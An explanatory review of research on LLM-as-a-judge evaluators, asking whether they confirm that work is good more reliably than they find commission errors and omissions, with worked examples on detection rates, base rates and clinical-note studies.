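# Are AI evaluators better at confirming quality than at finding hidden flaws?

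## What the question is and how an evaluator's errors are measured

Language models now check much of the work that other language models produce. A judge, or evaluator, is a model that receives a piece of work, usually with instructions or source material to compare it against, and returns a score or a verdict. A critic is a similar model that is also asked to name specific faults. Researchers disagree about whether judges confirm that good features are present more reliably than they detect small errors and missing content.

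Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report a case that shows the difficulty. A medical consultation established that the patient was allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The researchers deleted the allergy from a sound note of that consultation, and the note still read naturally. They ran their best single-prompt judge three times on the transcript and the altered note, and it passed the note each time. A physician who had not seen the judge's verdict confirmed that the allergy was missing.

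The deletion was artificial, but the error is common. *One note in three* (2026), by Fox, Markham and colleagues, audited three commercial products that draft notes from consultations. Missing or wrong allergy and medication information made up the largest group of errors, 111 of the 618 that survived checking. A clinician who relies on such a note could prescribe the wrong drug, and an automated check that passes the note adds false reassurance.

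### Where judges work

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) groups uses of LLM judges by whether they assess other models, data, or the actions of autonomous agents. Benchmarks are the most familiar setting. Of the 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 37 used judges to score or compare outputs without affecting any model's training. Another 9 used the judge as one component of a multi-agent system, and 3 used its scores to train a model.

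That last use gives the judge much more influence. In the experiments of *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the model in training writes eight answers to each query, a judge scores them, and the training method reinforces the answers that scored above the others. If all eight receive the same score, they provide no learning signal. The reward therefore does not discourage a flaw that the judge never marks down.

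Judges also filter data and review finished work. *DKL* (2026) used a Llama model to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and discarded every pair rated below 10. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that looks for bugs in nearly every code change at the company, where output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and human review had become the bottleneck. A missed fault does more harm in review than in a benchmark, because the work may not be checked again.

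### Three tasks under one name

An instruction such as "check that this note is accurate and complete" bundles together three different jobs.

One of an evaluator's tasks is to confirm that a requested feature is present, such as a section on allergies in a medical note. The evaluator knows what to look for and needs to find only one passage to confirm it.

Another task is to find a subtle commission error, which is a fault in something the work contains. In one consultation from the audit, the clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. The error is subtle because the sentence is plausible and differs only slightly from the correct one. The judge can find it by comparing that line with the transcript.

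Noticing an omission requires a different kind of check. The transcript supports every sentence in the clindamycin note, so verifying each one would not reveal the fault. The judge must work out from the transcript what the note should contain and then notice that one item is missing. The judge also needs some sense of which omissions matter, because they can be grave or trivial and a good note leaves out a lot on purpose.

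Judges can blur these categories. Fox and colleagues cite a test by the UK medicines regulator in which a judge of radiology summaries conflated omissions with unsupported statements, while radiologists kept the two apart. The wording of the question also matters. If someone already suspects that the allergy is missing and asks about it by name, the judge only has to look it up. A good result there is weak evidence that the same judge would have flagged the omission unprompted.

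### The measures

When a judge must accept or flag each piece of work, its detection rate is the share of flawed works it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound works it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. The filter in *DKL* removed about 71% of the question-and-answer pairs that people had marked as ill-formed. It also removed 26% of all the pairs for one book and 32% for another, so how well it worked depends on how many of the discarded pairs were sound.

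Researchers usually report these rates as true positive and true negative rates. The names are easy to misread because they depend on which class is called "positive". Some researchers use valid work as the positive class, while others, especially in safety testing, use the violation. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that switching the labels swaps the two rates.

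| Measure | If "sound" is the positive class | If "flawed" is the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | true negative rate (specificity) | true positive rate (sensitivity, recall) |
| False-alarm rate | 1 − true positive rate | 1 − true negative rate |

A "high true positive rate" can therefore mean either that a judge rarely flags good work or that it catches most bad work, which are nearly opposite strengths.

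Both rates depend on two separate properties of the judge. Its threshold is how much evidence of a fault it needs before it flags a work. Its discrimination is how well it separates flawed from sound work at any threshold. The distinction comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. For example, if a nervous sentry and a relaxed one hear equally well, the nervous one will raise more alarms, both true and false, because his threshold is lower.

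Researchers usually report discrimination as the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUC is the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen flawed work more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, separates a model's discrimination from its threshold because they call for different repairs. A model that discriminates badly needs better training data or a better architecture, while one with a badly placed threshold needs only recalibration. Moving the threshold alone is difficult, however. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models tell AI-written from human text, tried to do it by stating in the prompt that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from an AI.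 This should change how readily a model answers "AI" without changing how well it can tell the texts apart. Cacioli instead varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found that this changed measured discrimination as well as the threshold.

Paired discrimination is a stricter comparison. Researchers take a flawless work, make a copy with one fault, and have the judge score both. The measure is how often the flawed copy scores lower, with ties counting as half. If a judge orders 30 of 100 pairs correctly, orders 10 the wrong way round and gives equal scores to the other 60, its paired discrimination is 0.30 plus half of 0.60, or 0.60. Pairing holds constant everything else that might affect the score, such as length, subject or style. It also makes the test unrealistic, since a hospital checking a real note has no perfect copy to compare it with. Fox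 and colleagues therefore treat the paired figure as an upper limit on capability and report detection on single notes separately.

### A thousand outputs

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 75 are invalid. A judge accepts 96% of the valid outputs and flags 25% of the invalid ones, so its false-alarm rate is 4% and its detection rate is 25%. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured rates close to these for judges of programming feedback in *Beyond Consensus*.

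The judge accepts 888 of the 925 valid outputs and wrongly flags the other 37. It flags about 19 of the 75 invalid outputs and accepts the other 56. It is right in about 907 of the 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 90.7%.

A "judge" that accepts everything without reading it would be right 925 times out of 1,000, or 92.5%. The working judge is right less often, so by accuracy, the most common measure of quality, it is worse than having no judge.

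The judge is still of some use. The 944 outputs it accepts include 56 invalid ones, so the invalid share falls from 7.5% to about 6%, a small improvement for reading a thousand outputs. Its rejections are not very informative either. Of the 56 outputs it flags, only 19 are invalid, so a person who follows up every flag will find about two false alarms for each real fault, and may well start to ignore the flags.

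The trouble comes from the base rate, the share of all works that are flawed. Call it b, and write D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate. Then

accuracy = (1 − b)(1 − F) + bD.

When b is small, the first term is much larger than the second, and accuracy mostly measures how rarely the judge flags sound work. The judge is more accurate than the rubber stamp only if it catches more faults than it raises false alarms, that is, if bD is larger than (1 − b)F. With these rates, that requires a base rate above roughly 14%. The table keeps the same judge and changes only the work it evaluates.

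| Share of work that is flawed | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.5% | 50% | 86% |
| 7.5% | 90.7% | 92.5% | 34% |
| 1% | 95.3% | 99% | 6% |

A judge's accuracy can rise from 60% to 95% with no change in its ability if the sample contains more sound work. Testing on a realistic sample, in which most work is sound, therefore tends to overstate how good the judge is. A test set that is half sound and half flawed avoids this problem, but the share of rejections that are correct will be much higher than in actual use.

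Choosing by accuracy can also lead to the wrong judge. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 samples, 83 of them violations. Judge A misses 20 violations and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B misses 36 and raises 69. B has the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the detection rate and the share of sound work accepted. It does not depend on the base rate, and a judge that accepts everything scores 0.5. The judge in the worked example scores about 0.6. Balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, which will not suit every purpose. If a false alarm takes up an hour of an expert's time and a missed violation does little harm, B may be the better choice.

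A judge's errors also distort comparisons between systems. Collot and colleagues show that a judge shrinks the true difference between two systems by a factor equal to its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0.21 in the worked example. If one system gets 80% of its outputs right and another 90%, this judge will pass 91.8% of the first and 93.9% of the second, so a ten-point gap looks like about two. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything and therefore gives every system a perfect score. The paper also shows how to correct the average, given good estimates of both rates from human-labelled examples. The correction recovers roughly how many outputs are flawed but not which ones, and someone about to act on a particular clinical note needs to know whether that note is flawed.

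A single pair of rates cannot show whether a stricter version of the same judge would do better, but a standard assumption allows an estimate. Suppose the judge's suspicion scores for sound and flawed work follow two bell curves of equal width. The estimate is rough, because the widths were unequal in the three models that Cacioli tested. Under this assumption, a judge with 25% detection at 4% false alarms has an AUC of about 0.78, and lowering its threshold until it flags 20% of sound work would raise detection to about 59%. On the thousand outputs, it would catch about 44 invalid ones instead of 19, but would also flag 185 good ones. The invalid share of what it accepts would drop to 4%, and its accuracy would fall to 78%.

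### Four views

There are four competing accounts of what is wrong with AI judges. Fox and colleagues argue that an omission leaves no text for a judge to examine, so rewording the question changes how often the judge flags omissions without making the flags much more informative. Jain and colleagues describe judges as agreeable, too ready to approve whatever they are given. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which judges label clinically valid statements as errors because the transcript does not contain them word for word. A more hopeful view is that the whole gap comes from weak models answering too quickly, and that stronger models and longer reasoning should close it.

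These accounts differ first in what they predict about threshold and discrimination. If judges are merely lenient, their discrimination should be decent, and a stricter threshold should let them detect many more flaws. If omissions give judges nothing to check, discrimination should be near 0.5 for omissions at any threshold, but well above 0.5 for commission errors. Leniency alone gives no reason to expect that difference.

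The false-alarm rate bears most directly on the complaint that judges reject too much sound work. That complaint and the charge of leniency can both be true, of different judges or of one judge on different tasks. A judge can also flag a third of all sound work and still miss most of what is flawed. The hopeful view requires detection of omissions to catch up with detection of commission errors. Rising scores alone don't show this, because both could improve for years without the gap narrowing. A direct experiment would be to give the judge a list of what the work ought to contain and have it check the items one at a time. The list should help a great deal if the judge missed omissions because nothing pointed to them, but only a little if the judge was just being lenient.

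## The view that evaluators cannot see what is missing

Some argue that omissions are a special problem because they are hard to find. A reviewer may have to redo the work to figure out what the author should have written.

### Why an omission has no witness

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) states this view precisely for answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers that graders use. A key can contain a wrong answer (a commission error) or lack a right one (an omission).

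Suppose the reviewer of an answer key has a perfect oracle that will tell her whether any candidate answer she names belongs in the key. She can find every wrong entry by asking about each entry in turn, because all the wrong entries are already in the key.

To find a missing answer, the evaluator has to name a candidate outside the key and ask the oracle about it. If there are more such candidates than she can ask about, at least one goes unchecked, and what she has learned is consistent with that candidate either belonging in the key or not. She therefore cannot tell a complete key from an incomplete one, even though the oracle never makes a mistake. Chen and colleagues call omissions "witness-poor" for this reason.

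The argument also applies to human reviewers, as Chen and colleagues say explicitly. They claim only that a reviewer in this position cannot certify that nothing is missing. She may still notice a particular omission because she knows the subject or happens to think of the right candidate. She could also know that there should be twelve answers, count ten, and conclude that two are missing without knowing which.

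The proof applies when many things could be missing and nobody has listed them. That fits a research plan that lacks a control experiment, or a set of software tests that lacks an edge case. It fits a clinical note less well, because the consultation transcript is finite and a reader could check the note for each statement in it. When a judge has the transcript and still misses the clindamycin allergy, the proof alone does not explain the failure.

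Chen and colleagues also tested models as critics of answer keys. They used 240 questions asking which words can have a given meaning, with answers from WordNet, a database of English synonyms. Each key came in three versions: one correct, one with two wrong words added, and one with two correct words deleted. The models had to list which words to remove and which to add.

The open Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters caught 71% of the planted wrong words and recovered 10% of the deleted ones. The 14-billion-parameter model caught 86% and recovered 15%. The 72-billion-parameter model recovered 38% of the deleted words, but it also proposed about 5.5 unsupported additions for every word it correctly recovered, compared with about one for the smaller models. Most of its apparent improvement on omissions could come from suggesting more words.

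WordNet lacks some genuine synonyms, so a critic's correct suggestion can be counted as a false alarm. A further test avoided this problem by using mechanical rules, such as "contains a double letter". The critic, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, was given a list of 15 words, a rule, and a key that was supposed to list every word that fits. It caught 94% of the planted errors and 64% of the deletions, but it also proposed removals for 64% of the correct keys and additions for 54% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 0.30 for planted errors and 0.09 for deletions, and the second figure is too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

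The proof does not apply to this result, because the critic had all 15 candidates and a rule that settles each one. The problem must be in how the model reads. The paper's main experiments did not let models reason before answering, and reasoning could help a lot with a rule this simple.

If critics mostly find wrong entries, repeated review will make an answer key more accurate without making it more complete. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in a system they operated that had produced 43,227 school test items. Among failures on fill-in-the-blank items, an automated grader attributed 316 to answers missing from the key and 33 to wrong answers in it. The system already put each key through an adversarial self-review, and over successive rounds wrong entries fell while omissions rose. The ratio of 316 to 33 is uncertain, since the grader repeated its failing verdicts on these items only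 25% of the time. The grader did report those 316 omissions, so automated graders can detect at least some omissions.

### AbsenceBench

The best-known evidence that the problem lies in the models comes from a test that gives them all the information they need. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements deleted, and asked them to list exactly what was missing. In the poetry version, the prompt presents the copy as a student's recitation and asks which lines the student missed.

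The benchmark has 4,302 instances, which use poems, number sequences, or pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). The original and the copy together average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short for these models. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve every instance.

They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of reported lines that are missing with the share of missing lines that the model reports. A model that copies the whole original reports every missing line but scores badly, because most of what it reports is not missing.

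The best of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on pull requests, where no model scored above 40%. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 42.0%.

These scores are for models from the first half of 2025 and are now out of date. The web page for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists the same models at the top. A current model that can run code could compare the two files with a program. The experiments that Fu and colleagues ran to explain the low scores are more relevant now than the scores.

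The first of these was a control for insertions. Three of the models received documents with extra lines added at the same rate as the earlier deletions, and had to find the additions. All three scored about 99.5% on poetry and at least 86.2% on pull requests. Their scores on omissions were 56.9% lower on average.

The gap is striking, but the control was easy. The inserted lines came from *Harry Potter*, and a model can spot a sentence about Hogwarts in a poem, and even more easily in a block of code, without looking at the original. A fairer control would insert another plausible line of verse, so that the model had to compare the two documents.

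A line missing from the copy is an extra line in the original, so a model given both documents has the same information whether it is looking for missing lines or added ones. If models find missing lines much harder to detect than equally inconspicuous added lines, the cause has to be in how they process text.

Fu and colleagues suggest that these models miss deletions because of attention, the mechanism by which transformers like them move information around. Each position in the text produces a query. The model compares that query with a key at each position it can access, and draws information mainly from the positions whose keys match best. A deleted line occupies no position, so it has no key for a query to match.

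To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The three models they tried all improved:

| Model | Average F1, no marker | Average F1, with marker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

A row of underlines in place of the words also helped, though less.

This fits the attention hypothesis but does not establish it. The marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help a person comparing two long poems too. Even without a marker, a deletion leaves a trace that a model could attend to, because it puts lines next to each other that were separated in the original. Fu and colleagues offer the explanation only as an initial hypothesis.

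Fu and colleagues also found that models did worse when fewer lines were missing, especially in poems and number sequences. This may be partly arithmetic, because the same number of false reports lowers F1 more when there are few real omissions to find. Fu and colleagues think scattered single gaps are harder to detect than long runs of deleted text. Either way, a judge checking a clinical note with one missing allergy faces one of the harder cases.

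AbsenceBench is easier than real review in one respect, as the paper acknowledges. In real review, a judge does not normally have a complete original to compare against, and what is missing is usually a fact that could be worded in many ways. Nobody can insert markers where something is missing either, since they would first have to find the omissions.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

To test omissions of that harder kind, Fox and colleagues first needed notes that were certainly missing a particular fact but were otherwise sound. Existing collections pair recorded consultations with clinicians' notes, which researchers often treat as the correct answer. Fox and colleagues compared 98 of these notes, from two collections, with their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other.

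The researchers therefore built the answer key from the transcripts. For each consultation, a model listed the facts a complete note should contain, without seeing any note. Three other model calls checked the list for unsupported claims, trivia and information from outside the transcript. On consultations whose facts people had already written out, this procedure recovered 646 of the 650 facts. The researchers then used the list to repair the clinician's note, and they used the repaired note as the sound one in each pair.

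Removing a fact completely was surprisingly hard, partly because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. A panel of models from different families checked each attempt, and only 71 of 126 passed. The researchers discarded the other 55, most of which left some trace of the fact or made the note read unnaturally.

This produced 500 pairs of notes, with the two notes in each pair differing by one fault. The main evaluation used 495 of these pairs. In 293 of them a fact was missing from one note, and in the other 202 the researchers had added or altered something. They also recorded how serious each omission was and how much of the missing fact remained elsewhere in the note.

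The researchers then built eight judges, one for each combination of three two-way choices. Each judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note ("support" in the table) or also whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers used either one answer or eight combined. The middle columns show paired discrimination, where 0.5 is chance, and the last two show how often each judge flagged single notes.

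| Judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Commission errors | Omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
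| Support and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The lowest figure for commission errors, 0.79, is well above the highest for omissions, 0.63. Only the bottom four rows, which range from 0.54 to 0.63, are a fair test of omission detection, because nobody had asked the judges in the top four to look for omissions.

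Even the best judge scored the note with the omission below the flawless version in only 43% of pairs. It gave the two notes the same score in 41% and scored the flawed note higher in the remaining 16% or so.

Simple leniency does not easily explain these results, because a stricter threshold should largely correct it. For single notes with omissions, the eight judges' AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.58, so no threshold would have separated those notes well from sound ones. The two judges that flagged the most notes with omissions (40% and 42%) also flagged about 32% of the sound notes. Rewording the prompt shifted the judges' thresholds much more than their ability to tell flawed notes from sound ones.

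The same design did far better on errors in what a text says. Fox and colleagues ran their best judge on MEDEC, a separate collection of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, none of them omissions. Its AUC was 0.81 there, compared with 0.58 for omissions in their own notes. The structural view, unlike leniency, predicts that a judge will discriminate well on errors in the text but near chance on omissions.

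#### When part of the fact survives

The fact was completely missing from the note in 150 pairs. A fragment of it survived in 86, and the note still stated it in full elsewhere in 57. The best judge's paired discrimination was 0.69 when the fact was completely missing, 0.61 when a fragment survived, and 0.53 when the full fact appeared elsewhere.

Dropping a fact from one section of a note is a real defect even if the fact appears elsewhere, though a milder one than losing it altogether. In response to the objection that the judge was right to pass such notes, Fox and colleagues point out that the surviving statement was nearly always under a different heading. An examination finding might be missing from the examination section but still mentioned in the clinician's impression, and a colleague who read only the examination section would miss it. However, more than half of the restatements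 were in the assessment and plan, which most readers would look at.

Including these cases in the average therefore makes judges look somewhat worse at finding omissions than they are. It is probably better to compare complete removals (0.69) with commission errors (0.94), and that gap is still large. The same judge did only a little better on critical omissions (0.68) than on peripheral ones (0.57).

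#### How far the result reaches

Other judges also scored lower on omissions than on commission errors. Fox and colleagues' own commercial judge, which checks notes for unsupported claims, scored 0.89 on commission errors and 0.52 on omissions. G-Eval, a widely used method that scores several named qualities separately, scored 0.89 and 0.57. One type of judge, which listed the facts in the transcript before looking for them in the note, scored higher on omissions than on commission errors.

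All of these used a GPT-family model. The researchers also ran two of the eight designs on a Gemini-family model, with the prompts unchanged. With that model, the designs scored 0.95 and 0.96 on commission errors and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of them flagged about 20% of notes with omissions while flagging at most 3.6% of sound ones, which no GPT-family judge in the table did. That detection rate is low but usable, and it suggests that how badly judges do on omissions depends a good deal on the model.

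Reasoning confounds the comparison between the families. The GPT-family judges had to answer without any reasoning, in at most 1,024 tokens, because Fox and colleagues wanted to match the cost of evaluation in the field. The Gemini-family model could not run with reasoning switched off, so its better result could come from the model, the reasoning, or both. Allowing some reasoning also raised the GPT-family scores on omissions, but it did not remove the gap. The figures in the table therefore describe cheap, quick judges and should not be read as an upper limit.

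A second weakness is that all 202 commission pairs came from an earlier version of the benchmark, while most of the omission pairs were new. The planted commission errors could have been too obvious. There is some evidence of this, because the best judge's paired discrimination fell from 0.94 on the planted errors to 0.83 on the errors in MEDEC, but 0.83 is still well above 0.69. When Fox and colleagues used only the newer omission pairs, the gap between the two kinds of error grew slightly, from 0.31 to 0.33.

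The omissions have had no equivalent outside check. Models selected the facts that a complete note should contain, and no independent clinicians have confirmed that leaving out each one would make the note inadequate. If some of the deleted facts were dispensable, a judge was right not to flag their absence. The modest score on critical omissions suggests that this is not the main reason judges missed deletions, but models also rated which omissions were critical.

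The four researchers work at Composo, a firm that sells evaluation tools and benefits from a finding that ordinary judges fail, and they recommend their own remedy. They disclose this and have released the notes, prompts and verdicts so others can check the work. They also cite an independent study by DeLucia and colleagues, which found that judges performed at or slightly above chance when assessing whether medical chatbot answers were complete. That study did not test commission errors, so it supports the claim that judges miss omissions but not the claim that they catch commission errors more reliably.

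### Where the omission gets lost

An audit of economic research gives a similar pair of numbers but a different explanation for the errors. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews studies estimating a policy's effect by comparing places that adopted it with places that did not. Such comparisons rest on assumptions, for example that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. The system checks whether each study reports adequate evidence for eleven such assumptions and related requirements.

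The researchers wrote a short artificial study that met all eleven requirements and made 33 flawed versions of it. In 22 they rewrote a passage to describe a flawed design (commission errors), and in 11 they deleted the passage that supplied the evidence (omissions). The system, using GPT-4o, by then an old model, caught 86% to 91% of the commission errors over three runs but only 5 of the 11 omissions (45%).

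The system's search step, not the judge, caused all six missed omissions, although the result looks like the same asymmetry in a new field. The system searches the study for relevant passages and calls the judge only if it finds some. With the passage deleted, the search found nothing, and the system recorded "unknown". When the researchers skipped the search and gave the judge the emptied section, the judge flagged all 11 omissions and 86% of the commission errors. It also raised more false alarms, on 21% of checks of the sound study instead of 9%.

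Treating every "unknown" as a possible omission would be a poor fix for the original system on real papers. In a trial on five published studies, the system returned "unknown" for 22 of 55 assessments, and in 19 of those 22, both human annotators had found relevant evidence in the paper.

The audit is thus weak support for the view that judges cannot see what is missing. The judge did well once it had a specific requirement and an empty space where the evidence should have been. This is much easier than checking whether anything at all is missing, because the rubric had already named the item. The audit does show that an automated review can miss omissions before any judge has a chance to catch them. Many systems first search a document for relevant passages, and a search for a deleted passage tends to return nothing or something irrelevant.

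*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the structural view, because in its experiments models handled missing numbers better than wrong ones. The researchers either deleted an intermediate number from a chain of reasoning or replaced it with a wrong one. When the change came late in the chain, a small Gemma model still reached the correct answer 98% of the time after a deletion, but only 35% of the time after a replacement. Across early, middle and late changes, it flagged the wrong numbers only 34% of the time.

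The results changed when models judged finished solutions. Judges of all sizes often passed solutions with a deleted step. The researchers had expected judges to catch deleted steps more often than invented facts. They found no such difference in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and a 26-billion-parameter model caught invented facts more often.

A plausible explanation is that a model notices a gap when the gap stops it from doing something. A model solving a problem has to work out a missing number before it can continue, but a judge reading a finished solution can follow it without the missing step. Similarly, nothing else in the clindamycin note depended on the allergy, so a judge could read the note without needing it. If so, omissions are hard for judges to notice partly because judges read passively, and a judge that had to use the work might notice more.

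Research on images casts doubt on the attention hypothesis as a general explanation. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), researchers edited photographs to remove an essential part, such as the needle of a pressure gauge or the front wheels of a wheelchair, and asked models whether the part was visible. The models answered correctly for 94 to 100% of the unedited photographs, but often said the removed part was visible in the edited ones. An edited photograph still has pixels where the part used to be, so the model has something to attend to, and the question names the part.

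The researchers also applied a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe separated edited from original photographs with a score of 0.89 to 0.94, while the model's immediate answers reached 0.82. After reasoning, the model answered correctly for only 29% of the edited photographs. Perhaps the model detects that the part is missing but still answers as if it were there, because gauges normally have needles. This remains a guess, since the researchers acknowledge that the probe may have picked up traces of the editing instead. If it is right, the error does not come from having nothing to attend to, and a judge might similarly overlook missing allergies in a note because it expects a competent note to record them.

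In real documents, a judge also has to know which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a detector trained on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used, so it learned from what clinicians themselves chose to include. On new admissions, the detector was better than a prompted LLM judge at predicting which sentences of the record were important.

Two physicians then reviewed the findings of *OmitEHR* and of a pipeline that relied on a language model throughout, for 25 hospital admissions, without knowing which system had produced them. *OmitEHR* found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary that at least one physician confirmed, and the pipeline found 3.3. The language model could therefore find real omissions when its task was to look for them in the record, but it missed at least two more per summary that a better estimate of what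 clinicians consider important would have turned up.

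## The view that evaluators are too ready to approve

On the leniency view, evaluators can often tell good work from bad but need too much evidence before they object. They would then be better at confirming quality than at finding flaws because of a bias towards approval, and the model would already have the information needed to catch more flaws.

*Represented but misread* gives an example from outside grading. In pilot work, four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages were written by a person or an AI. Each model identified at most 16% of the AI messages, whatever the prompt. The models also rated their confidence, and Claude Opus 4.6's ratings separated the two kinds of message with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, though its answers alone would have suggested that it could barely tell them apart. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUC of 0.20 to 0.34, which is below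 chance, so a badly placed threshold does not fully explain its errors.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for separating the two properties. With D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate, they are

d′ = z(D) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(D) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The first quantity, d′, measures discrimination and is 0 at chance. The second, c, measures the threshold. It is 0 when a judge misses flawed work as often as it flags sound work, and positive when the judge is reluctant to flag anything. The leniency view predicts a respectable d′ and a high c.

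### Feedback on student programs

The main evidence comes from Jain and colleagues, the source of the detection and false-alarm rates in the earlier worked example. They used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had submitted for 69 assignments. Fourteen models each corrected the programs and wrote feedback on particular lines. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14.

Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. They counted it as valid if it identified a problem, suggested an improvement or merely explained the code, and as invalid if it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that did not exist. Of the 5,973 items they labelled, 453 (7.6%) were invalid. All of these were commission errors, so the study does not measure omissions.

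The judges received a prompt with the assignment, the student's program, the corrected version and the test results, along with a warning that the feedback might be invalid. They had to list the student's mistakes and compare them with the corrections before classifying each line of feedback.

Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but flagged less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The 14 judges were unanimously correct on about 58% of the valid items and only 2% of the invalid ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges struggle mainly with omissions, because they missed most of the errors they were shown.

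Gemini 2.5 Pro, the exception, flagged 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest rate of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest rate. In the worked example of a thousand outputs, it would catch 40 of the 75 invalid ones instead of 19, but would wrongly flag 150 valid ones instead of 37.

Gemini 2.5 Pro looks like a better judge than the typical one, but it may only have been stricter. Its discrimination (d′) was about 1.07 and its threshold (c) was 0.45, while a judge with 25% detection and 4% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.08 and a c of 1.21. Under the bell-curve assumption, Gemini had the same discrimination as the typical judge and differed only in its threshold, as the leniency view predicts. The match in d′ is partly luck, since 25% and 4% are rounded limits, not any one judge's scores.

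Another result fits the leniency view less well. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the invalid items (29% according to a figure caption in the paper). If each judge had independently missed 75% of the invalid items, all 14 would have missed only about 2% of them, or about 10% at a miss rate of 85%. The judges therefore tended to miss the same items, which is why Jain and colleagues found that letting a minority of judges veto an item helped only up to a point. A stricter threshold would catch the items that all 14 missed only if the judges found them at least slightly more suspect than sound feedback, and yes-or-no verdicts cannot show whether they did.

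Even the newest models in the study, GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, came out in the first half of 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current judges.

### Weaker judges and newer ones

A year earlier, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had noticed a similar pattern on a much easier task. Their AI judges marked answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with the reference answers in the prompt. Human markers agreed with one another about 98.5% of the time. The weaker judges recognised roughly as many right answers as the best judges did, but far fewer wrong ones.

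Thakur and colleagues described this with a simple model. A judge gives the right verdict with probability P, and otherwise guesses, saying "correct" with probability L. This implies

detection rate = P + (1 − P)(1 − L)

false-alarm rate = (1 − P)(1 − L)

The Llama 2 judge with 70 billion parameters had an estimated P of 0.66 and L of 0.99. With those values, it would catch about 66% of wrong answers and reject almost no right ones. GPT-4 Turbo, with P at 0.87 and L at 0.69, would catch 91% and reject 4% of right answers. Most of the judges had an L well above 0.5.

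In this model, leniency does harm only when the judge can't tell whether an answer is correct. A weak judge is often unsure and then guesses "correct", so its low detection rate for wrong answers comes from both poor discrimination and bias.

Detection also depended on the type of error. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of those that gave just part of what the question required, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. A lenient judge might well accept incomplete answers as close enough. But the structural view also predicts that evaluators will have more trouble with these answers, so this result doesn't favour either view.

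*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models, of up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of solutions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judges again had the reference answer. Each gave 64,824 verdicts per setting, and the best was right 89.55% of the time. Among the top three, roughly 60 to 65% of errors came from accepting wrong solutions.

That share may understate the bias, because it depends on how many of the solutions were wrong. If a quarter were wrong, a judge that erred on 10.5% of all solutions, with wrong acceptances making up 62% of its errors, would accept 26% of the wrong solutions and reject only 5% of the right ones.

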